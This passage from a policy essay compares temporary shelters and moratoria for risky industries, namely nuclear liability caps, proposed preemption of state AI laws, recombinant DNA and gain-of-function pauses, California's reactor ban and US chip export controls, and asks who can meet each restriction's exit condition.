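The incentives also created a group with a strong interest in keeping them. In 2024 about 500 manufacturers outside the city of Manaus were receiving them, according to *Emenda 1737* (Moro, 2024), a Senate amendment to a tax reform bill. Manaus has its own incentives, and Moro warned that the bill would make goods from the rest of the country at least 12% more expensive. Part of the argument for keeping support was now that competitors in Manaus had it too.

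## Temporary shelter for risky industries: nuclear liability and state AI laws

Brazilian buyers paid for the reserved computer market through higher prices. When a government shelters a dangerous industry from the cost of its accidents, the people exposed to the danger bear that cost instead, and only if an accident happens. In 1957, the US Congress gave nuclear power this kind of shelter for ten years, and it has since extended the shelter to the end of 2065. Since 2025, lawmakers and the Trump administration have tried to shelter AI developers from state regulation, and some of their proposals set a fixed term.

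### A ten-year answer to an insurance problem

American companies gained the right to own reactors in 1954, but insurers would not sell them enough cover. Insurers normally set premiums by studying many past losses, and spread new losses over many customers. Nuclear power had no accident record and only a few reactors, and one disaster could have cost more than decades of premiums would bring in. Even when they pooled their resources, insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business without a limit on liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

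Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. If an accident harmed the public, private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million. The act capped liability at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 money. Victims of an accident that did $2 billion of damage would have borne $1.44 billion of it themselves unless Congress voted them more.

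The government's authority to cover new reactors was to run for ten years. The congressional committee behind the bill expected that by then engineers would have largely solved the problem of reactor safety and insurers would have enough experience to offer proper cover. In effect, the committee predicted that nuclear power would pass the Mill test by 1967. In a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, the economist Anthony Heyes writes that lawmakers embraced the act as short-term protection for an "infant industry".

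| Year passed | New end date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 (original act) | 1967 | Liability limit of $560 million, with $500 million from the government |
| 1964 | 1967 | Same end year as the original term |
| 1965 | 1977 | Federal share to fall as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | Industry pool of up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | Pool rises to $63 million per reactor |
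| 2003 | 2004 | Short extension only |
| 2005 | 2025 | Pool rises to $95.8 million per reactor |
| 2024 | 2065 | Forty more years |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts five extensions, but the amendments that Arceneaux and colleagues list, plus the 2024 law, make seven.

Congress let the authority lapse three times, in August 1987, in 2002 and again before the 2005 renewal, and took more than a year to restore it the first time. The lapses did the industry little harm, because a reactor that has the coverage keeps it for as long as it operates, and American utilities were not ordering new reactors in those years. A similar sunset clause in an AI law might let every model released before the deadline keep its legal protection permanently, which would give developers a reason to rush releases.

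In the draft sent to the NRC's commissioners in 2021, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended renewing the act for ten years so that Congress could reconsider it as old plants closed and new designs appeared, but Congress renewed it for forty.

### How the industry took over the government's share

Part of the shelter did end. In 1965 Congress decided that each dollar of private insurance above $60 million would reduce the government's $500 million by a dollar. In 1975 it added a second layer of cover, which costs operators very little until there is a serious accident. If the damage exceeds the primary insurance, operators owe an equal share of the excess for each large reactor, originally capped at $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the second layer to $400 million. Together with $160 million of primary insurance, this covered the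 whole $560 million, and the government no longer had a share to pay for large operating reactors.

This works much like the fixed import quota in Melitz's model, which stops restricting buyers as the home industry matures. The government's contribution shrank by formula as the nuclear industry grew, so no official had to certify that the industry was mature. But the formula applied only to the federal money. The limit on liability remains, and now equals the amount that the industry's two layers of coverage can raise.

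Today the primary insurance is $500 million per site, and the pool can raise $158 million from each of 95 reactors. The total is about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. No reactor must pay more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years. Doug Koplow of Earth Track, a consultancy that studies energy subsidies, calculated for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2011 that such delays cut the present value of a nominal $12.7 billion to about $8.5 billion.

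The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and more than $200 billion according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Congress has promised since 1975 to consider further help if damage exceeds the limit, but it has not specified where the money would come from.

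Reactors under 100 megawatts, the newest part of the industry, still have something like the original arrangement. They stay outside the pool, and the law limits their total liability to $560 million, with the government paying whatever their insurance does not cover. A single policy of at most $74 million could cover a plant with six small reactors designed by the company NuScale.

### Estimates of the subsidy

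The implicit subsidy is the difference between the price of full liability insurance and the price of the limited cover the law requires. Nobody sells the full cover, so economists have to guess what it would cost. The limited cover is cheap. The average premium for a reactor site in 2025 was about $1.5 million, according to the NRC.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from such premiums in 1990 and estimated a subsidy of up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and correcting the error cut the estimate by a factor of about ten. Grist reports a federal estimate of roughly $30 million per reactor per year, or $3 billion for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimates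 the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

The budget office multiplied the chance of a catastrophe by its cost, assuming that an accident causing $500 billion in damage would happen three times in every 100 million years. Those numbers give an expected loss of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of the published $600,000, and the office does not explain the gap. It warns against treating the result as precise. Even a premium of $6 million a year, ten times the office's estimate, would add only about 1% to the cost of the electricity. By the same ratio, Dubin and Rothwell's $33 million would add 5% or 6%.

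Heyes later dismissed both academic estimates as unreliable. The method assumes that insurers know the real probability of a disaster and set premiums accordingly, but no insurer knows that probability. Heyes's own guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, which produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even the lower end exceeds every other estimate here.

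Some defenders of the act say it provides no subsidy. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a pro-nuclear blog post, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the industry had received "no direct subsidy" through the act. Heyes rejects a similar argument by comparing the act to free car insurance, which helps a driver whether or not there is a crash.

The subsidy could be as small as the budget office thinks, and companies could still be right that they cannot do without it. An expected loss of $600,000 a year is trivial for a power company, but a tiny chance of losing everything may still deter investors if no insurer will take the risk. Companies also have an obvious reason to exaggerate their need, like the firms that conceal their maturity in models of infant-industry protection. After almost seventy years, the industry still considers the liability limits a prerequisite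 for building any new reactor in the United States, so by its own account it has not passed the Mill test.

### Prompt payment for victims

Supporters of the act say it helps victims as well as companies. In an ordinary lawsuit, a family living near a damaged reactor might have to prove negligence and work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was to blame. Under rules dating from 1966, if the NRC declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the family has to prove only its injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it. The operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault, and it includes living expenses for people who have to evacuate.

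After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the limit of the primary insurance. The NRC did not classify the accident as an extraordinary occurrence, so the no-fault rules have never been seriously tested.

Prompt payment does not require a limit on liability. Japan makes nuclear operators liable regardless of fault and without limit, though its government still had to intervene financially after Fukushima. Victims can collect only what the company can pay, so compulsory insurance may matter more to them than unlimited liability. The American act combines compulsory insurance with a cap, which makes it easy to defend the cap by citing the benefits of the insurance.

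### What limited liability does to safety

Suppose a safety device would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000. The device is worth $1 million a year to society. But if the operator would lose only $5 billion in such an accident, including the wrecked plant and lost business, the device is worth $50,000 a year to the operator. If it costs $300,000 a year, the operator will not buy it unless a regulator requires it.

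Removing the cap would not change that decision if the operator has only $5 billion to lose, since bankruptcy limits liability too. Trout (2024) uses this point in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* to defend a capped system for frontier AI. Developers would be liable without proof of fault for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The cap would be well above what a developer could pay, and developers would have to carry insurance up to it. Insurers with that much at stake would have reason to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

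Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect reactors. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's two top executives fired by telling the utility's board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers work hard to price each reactor site accurately, but that their losses in a catastrophe are also limited, because their policies cap what they owe. An insurer that owes at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 billion or $200 billion.

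The industry pool weakens the penalty further by spreading it. If an accident costs $10 billion, the primary insurance pays $500 million and each of the 95 reactors owes $100 million. The operator that caused the accident owes the pool the same amount per reactor as careful operators do. This gives operators a good reason to watch one another, but it punishes carelessness only mildly. A pool of frontier AI developers would have far fewer members. At the nuclear rate of $158 million each, five developers would raise only $790 million.

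Nobody has measured how much the cap affects nuclear safety. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid, so operators had strong reasons to avoid accidents even with limited liability. In a Canadian case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap made an accident more likely, but that nobody could say by how much. The Department of Energy (2023) argues that the indemnity it gives its own nuclear contractors supports safety. It can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, even though the government pays for the damage.

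An AI version would also need a clear trigger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should get. A radioactive release from a licensed site is comparatively easy to identify.

### Attempts to suspend state AI laws

Congress limited reactor operators' liability but kept them under a federal safety regulator, and some states went further and banned new reactors. The first major attempt to shelter AI firms from state laws offered no federal safety rules in exchange. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

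In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" for AI, during which governments would hold back from new regulation. This is close to the infant-industry argument, except that regulators are also supposed to learn, and a moratorium prevents them from learning by regulating.

In December 2025 President Trump tried something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order had no end date. In March 2026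 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced audits twice a year. They would also have had to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes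 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The sponsors came closest to infant-industry reasoning when Trahan promised to meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation". But Obernolte stressed keeping the United States in the lead, whereas Hamilton wanted protection for producers who were behind. A company with $500 million in revenue is also not a typical candidate for infant-industry protection.

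When Obernolte and other sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July, their summary said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This complaint is reasonable, but conflicting rules burden old companies as well as young ones, so it doesn't explain why a shelter should end after three years. The three-year term makes more sense as a concession to opponents or a deadline for Congress to write something better.

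The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up parts of the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Generally applicable law would remain in force, so people harmed by an AI system could presumably still sue. Developers would then bear more of the cost of an accident than reactor operators do under Price-Anderson.

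By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Democrats will control the House from January, and Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. This would give developers little shelter, since any state could set stricter rules. Someone would also have to decide whether a state or a federal law is more protective when the two differ.

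Federal pressure may already have changed state law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, a state that repeals a law under federal pressure has to pass it again to restore it once the pressure ends, so the effects of a three-year moratorium could similarly outlast it.

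### The temporary ban on internet taxes

Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model for an AI learning period. The act barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Supporters feared that thousands of tax authorities would each burden the young online industry. Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then several times for short periods, and made it permanent in February 2016.

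By then the internet was no longer an infant industry, but the ban was easier to defend than it had been in 1998. If it had lapsed, millions of people could have seen a new tax on their monthly bills, whereas few noticed the revenue their states were losing because of the ban. Most people would notice no such change if a moratorium on AI laws lapsed, so developers would probably have to do more of the lobbying for renewal.

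The two measures also differ in what happens if Congress keeps them too long. A state that cannot tax internet access can raise money in other ways. But if a state cannot require safety tests and no federal agency requires them, developers have less reason to find and fix dangers that mostly threaten other people.

### Shelter that hides the evidence

A liability cap also makes it harder to tell when an industry no longer needs one. If reactor operators had to buy full insurance, the premium would reflect how dangerous insurers thought reactors were, and a falling premium would be evidence that reactors were becoming safer. Because Congress capped liability, economists still have to guess at that premium. State AI laws can also produce evidence, because one state can try audits while another tries incident reports, and other states can compare the results. A moratorium on state laws would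 stop these experiments while regulators still know little about what works.

Developers might limit risks voluntarily during a moratorium, because an accident would damage their reputations and invite stricter laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the June draft, doubts that this is enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI would let federal law displace state rules only within a narrow area, and only once mandatory federal standards and independent checks are in place. Companies would then face fewer conflicting rules, but compliance would not protect them from lawsuits over harm they cause.

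## Safety moratoria in biology and nuclear power

Price-Anderson and the proposed moratoria on state AI laws were meant to hold back courts and regulators so that a risky industry could go ahead. Scientists and governments have also halted risky work until it could be done more safely. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) and resumed most of them within a year. The US government has twice suspended funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, from 2014 to 2017 and again since 2025. California has barred new nuclear reactors since 1976. All of these restrictions had exit conditions, but only the biologists could meet theirs without waiting for a government.

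### Seven months without some DNA experiments

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join the pieces and copy the result in bacteria. They had put frog DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had dropped a plan to add DNA from a monkey tumour virus, because colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" when other scientists then began requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, for the same kind of experiment.

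In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to put off experiments that would give bacteria new drug resistance or toxins, and experiments with DNA from animal tumour viruses. Their exit condition was modest. Scientists should wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions has been achieved", but they did not need proof of safety.

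The committee was worried because the technique was new, was spreading quickly and carried risks that nobody could estimate. The committee had no evidence that a recombinant organism had ever harmed anyone. It could not enforce the pause, and many scientists protested. But everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Compliance was probably easier because the letter did not restrict most biology and promised an international conference within months.

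About 150 scientists attended that conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They still could not measure the hazards, and they gave this as their reason for caution. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The standards would be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. They ruled out a few experiments that no existing laboratory could contain. The biologists therefore met their exit condition by agreeing on how to work under uncertainty, and the evidence about the hazards came later.

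### Containment and the loosening of the rules

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks and filtered air (P4). They also required biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could barely live outside a laboratory. For one class of experiments, the guidelines allowed no more than about one bacterium in 100 million to survive and pass on the new DNA.

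The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. Suppose a flask holds 10 billion bacteria and an accident lets one in a thousand, or 10 million, escape. If one in 100 million can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 0.1, so about nine such accidents in ten would leave no survivors. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but a technician who takes the wrong strain into an open laboratory defeats both at once.

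Containment requirements made some experiments difficult to carry out. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a British government laboratory at Porton Down to find a P4 room it could use. Genentech, a young Californian company, avoided the need for one by building its insulin gene from chemicals, and succeeded first.

The evidence for loosening the rules came from contained research. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA researchers put into it. NIH scientists then put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Berg's committee had asked researchers in 1974 to put off this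 kind of experiment, and a complete ban would have prevented it. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with K-12.

The biologists who wrote the rules also wanted to do the experiments, which created an obvious risk of capture. Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided not to rely on them, and in July 1976 its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the specialists, although they had relied on specialists for their information.

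The rules have lasted much longer than the pause. The 1976 guidelines have been revised many times and are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public comment period closed in October 2026.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is harmless, but the dispute concerns experiments that could make a dangerous germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2012 two teams published studies in which they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Influenza researchers had announced a voluntary pause that January, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

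The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. It stopped funding experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later let 10 of them resume under exemptions. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. Developing that policy required a commissioned study of risks and benefits, recommendations from an advisory board in 2016, and White House guidance in January 2017.

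NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would now need an extra review before NIH decided whether to fund them. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, would weigh each proposal's risks and benefits and judge whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Officials had created a procedure for deciding case by case, but scientists still disagreed about the hazard.

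Critics complained that outsiders could not tell how strictly the department applied this procedure. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says its auditors recommended in 2023 that the department adopt standard terms for identifying proposals that need the extra review. They also wanted it to publish more about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. The department had done neither by December 2025. If a pause ends because a review process exists, outsiders who cannot see how that process works also cannot judge whether ending the pause was justified.

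The eight experts GAO interviewed more than a decade after the pause began still disagreed about the value of the research. Seven said it had advanced knowledge of how germs infect people and cause disease, but they split evenly on whether it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments. Nearly all agreed that it was risky. Seven could not name any accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, while one believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused COVID-19. Nobody could run a convincing Bastable test on these opinions, because there is no agreed value for either the benefit lost to a pause or the harm avoided.

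### The suspension of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* records that the agency immediately stopped accepting new applications for it. In June NIH ended funding for some foreign projects and suspended the rest until a new policy took effect, according to an NIH notice that the University of Maine relayed to its researchers. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy and its critics, reports that the suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

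The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on July 20, 2026, more than fourteen months after Trump gave the White House science office 120 days to write it. The policy bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ such as the 1918 influenza virus. Research that could produce one of these outcomes is allowed only after a new review body finds that it falls outside the ban.

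The suspension continued under the new policy. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end once agencies have published their guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another passage gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance and described the flagged projects as paused.

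The policy calls the new panel an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies must create it, and government officials will sit on it. So the agencies that suspended the research also control when the suspension ends. They lose little by being late, whereas a laboratory with a suspended grant may lose its staff. The laboratory can do nothing to meet the condition for ending the suspension.

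The 1976 guidelines often let biologists move an experiment that was too risky for an ordinary laboratory to a more secure one. Under the 2026 policy, better containment alone will not qualify a prohibited experiment for funding. Scientists must write a "risk mitigation plan" that changes the experiment so that it no longer counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. For some of the suspended projects, the temporary halt may therefore become a ban with no end date, although the government must review the policy at least every four years.

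Microbiologists object that a ban gives up useful research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead. Tuberculosis is a good example for the critics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The case for a ban is that containment sometimes fails and a pandemic cannot be undone. But according to Huxiu, even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

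Another weakness of the ban is that it covers only federal money. Universities that receive such money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop that work. A funding ban could therefore push some experiments towards private sponsors, whose laboratories may get less scrutiny.

### California's wait for a waste site

In 1976, shortly before Californians voted on a ballot initiative that would have severely restricted nuclear power, the legislature passed a milder package. Voters then rejected the initiative by about two to one. The package barred the state from approving a new reactor until the federal government had approved a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and California's energy commission had found that this means existed. The Diablo Canyon plant, already under construction,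 was exempt.

The commission found in 1978 that no such means existed. San Diego's electric utility abandoned its planned Sundesert plant that year, after legislators declined to exempt it as well.

Pacific Gas and Electric, which was building Diablo Canyon, challenged California's ban in court because federal law leaves nuclear safety to federal regulators. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. It agreed that states may not regulate radiation safety, but held that they may decide whether they need a power plant and whether they can afford it. California had argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might become unexpectedly expensive or have to shut down. The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to investigate whether the legislature had another motive.

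The restriction survived because in law it was not a safety measure. The ruling also meant that California, unlike the biologists at Asilomar, could not write its own safety rules. It could keep, rewrite or repeal the condition, but only the federal government could meet it.

Congress tried to provide the waste disposal that California's moratorium on new reactors required. A 1982 law committed the federal government to start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998, and in 1987 Congress narrowed the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada would have had to store the waste and had no reason to help California build reactors, so it fought the project. The Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain in 2010, and no other site has replaced it. The government has paid power companies billions of dollars in damages for failing to collect the fuel, but this has not been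 enough to produce a site.

Supporters of the ban can fairly reply that the condition has not necessarily failed just because it remains unmet. The legislature did not want to add to a stock of waste that had nowhere to go, and there is still nowhere for it to go. But spent fuel has sat at power plants for decades. The condition therefore tests whether American politicians can agree on a permanent site, not whether operators can store the waste safely in the meantime.

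The reasons for the ban have also changed, though the condition has not. Penn reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026) that legislators now worry much less about spent fuel than about reaching the state's goal of fully clean electricity by 2045. In August 2026 they passed a bill commissioning a study of partly lifting the ban. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom publicly opposed extending the life of Diablo Canyon, now the state's only nuclear plant, as Baustin reported in *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations for California’s sole nuclear power plant* (2026).

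Wisconsin repealed a similar ban in 2016 and Kentucky relaxed its own in 2017, although neither state had got the federal disposal site it originally demanded. Kentucky now requires a plan for storing a new reactor's waste rather than a means of permanently disposing of it.

### Who could meet each condition

| Restriction | Condition for ending it | Who could meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
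| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | An attempt to evaluate the hazards and some agreement on open questions | Researchers, at their own conference | Ended for most experiments after 7 months |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | A federal policy on funding | The government that imposed it | Ended after 38 months |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | Agency guidance and a review body | The government that imposed it | In force after 18 months |
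| California reactor ban, 1976 | Federally approved means of permanent waste disposal | The federal government | In force after 50 years |

The restrictions lasted longer when the people who wanted them lifted had less control over whether the condition was met. Four cases cannot prove that this was the cause, especially since they differ in other ways. Burying nuclear waste requires a large construction project that some state has to host, while the biologists only had to agree on laboratory rules. The biologists also had more to lose from delay. American utilities ordered hardly any reactors anywhere after the 1970s, so for decades California's ban blocked few plants that anyone wanted to build.

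Letting the restricted group judge whether the condition has been met creates the opposite danger, that it will declare success too early. A third party is useful because it does not profit from a favourable verdict. Korea's foreign steel customers had their own reasons to reach a verdict, but a third party with nothing to gain from deciding may never do so.

The same problem would arise if a limit on frontier AI lasted until an international body had approved a method of testing models. Governments might never create the body, or one member might block approval of the method. Opponents of AI could also prolong the limit by obstructing work on the method, much as opponents of nuclear power can prolong California's ban by fighting waste sites in other states. Legislators could reduce the risk by naming a substitute certifier in advance, or by requiring a new vote if the body has not acted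 by a stated date. A new vote would invite more lobbying, but it would also let legislators reconsider a condition if the original reasons for it had weakened.

### Whether recombinant DNA was too easy a case

The hazards of recombinant DNA proved small, so almost any sensible process would have ended in looser rules. The ease of loosening them may therefore be weak evidence about a technology with grave dangers.

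In defence of the process, nobody knew in 1975 how the evidence would turn out. NIH began with strict guidelines, loosened them after experiments, and could have tightened them if the mice had fallen ill. But the evidence supported loosening, which was also in the biologists' interests, so only the brief pause tested their willingness to act against those interests. Bad results in 1979 would have meant years of tighter limits on their careers and on the new companies some of them had founded. The case therefore gives better evidence about how to relax a restriction than about whether scientists would keep one in place against their interests.

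The size of the hazard may also matter less than how easily people can test for it. Scientists could give the altered bacteria to mice and check whether the mice became infected. Nobody can ethically test whether an altered influenza virus would start a human pandemic, so researchers use ferrets and argue about how far the results apply to people.

When disasters are rare, an absence of accidents is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each laboratory doing this research had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a pandemic, twenty laboratories would have about an 82% chance of working for ten years without starting one. If the annual risk were one in 100,000, they would have a 99.8% chance. Ten years without a pandemic would therefore barely help distinguish the two risks, although the expected number of deaths differs a hundredfold.

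When officials cannot measure a hazard, they may prefer an exit condition they can verify, such as the publication of a policy or the creation of a panel. The government chose such conditions in 2014 and 2025. They are much easier to meet than a requirement to prove the research safe, which might have kept the 2014 pause in force indefinitely. But an agency can publish guidance without making any laboratory safer. If a limit on frontier AI ended when regulators issued their testing rules, it would end whether or not the tests could detect the dangers that justified it.

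## Chip export controls and the growth of Chinese chipmaking

The safety moratoria in biology and nuclear power each had a condition for ending, even if nobody could meet it. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 without setting a condition for lifting the limits. It acted for national security, not to give AI safety researchers time to catch up. But as a side effect, the limits kept foreign competitors out of the Chinese market, as a Chinese tariff would have done.

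### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and of equipment for making advanced chips. BIS restated its reasons in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It wanted to keep advanced AI from certain foreign militaries and intelligence services, which it expected to use the technology for faster military decisions, autonomous systems, jamming and surveillance of citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also describes a broader aim of preserving the American lead in chips and slowing China's development of competing ones. This second aim gives officials no obvious point at which to end the controls, because staying ahead of a rival is never finished.

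Nvidia responded much as Japanese motorcycle makers had to the 700 cc tariff, by slowing the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the results in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds around total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do per second. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted press reports that further updates would come at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory and runs trained models well. In December 2024 BIS also restricted that kind of memory and additional manufacturing tools.

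The diffusion rule of January 2025 extended licensing to the whole world. It exempted 18 close partners, capped the total computing power most other countries could buy, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and several partner governments protested against the rule. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

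### The H20 and H200 reversals

DeepSeek released models in January 2025 that were almost as good as the leading American ones. Chinese companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips to run them, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department reversed itself in July, and in August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. President Trump defended the deal by calling the chip obsolete. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it.

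The United States and China also bargained over other export controls in the same months. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnet exports to American firms.

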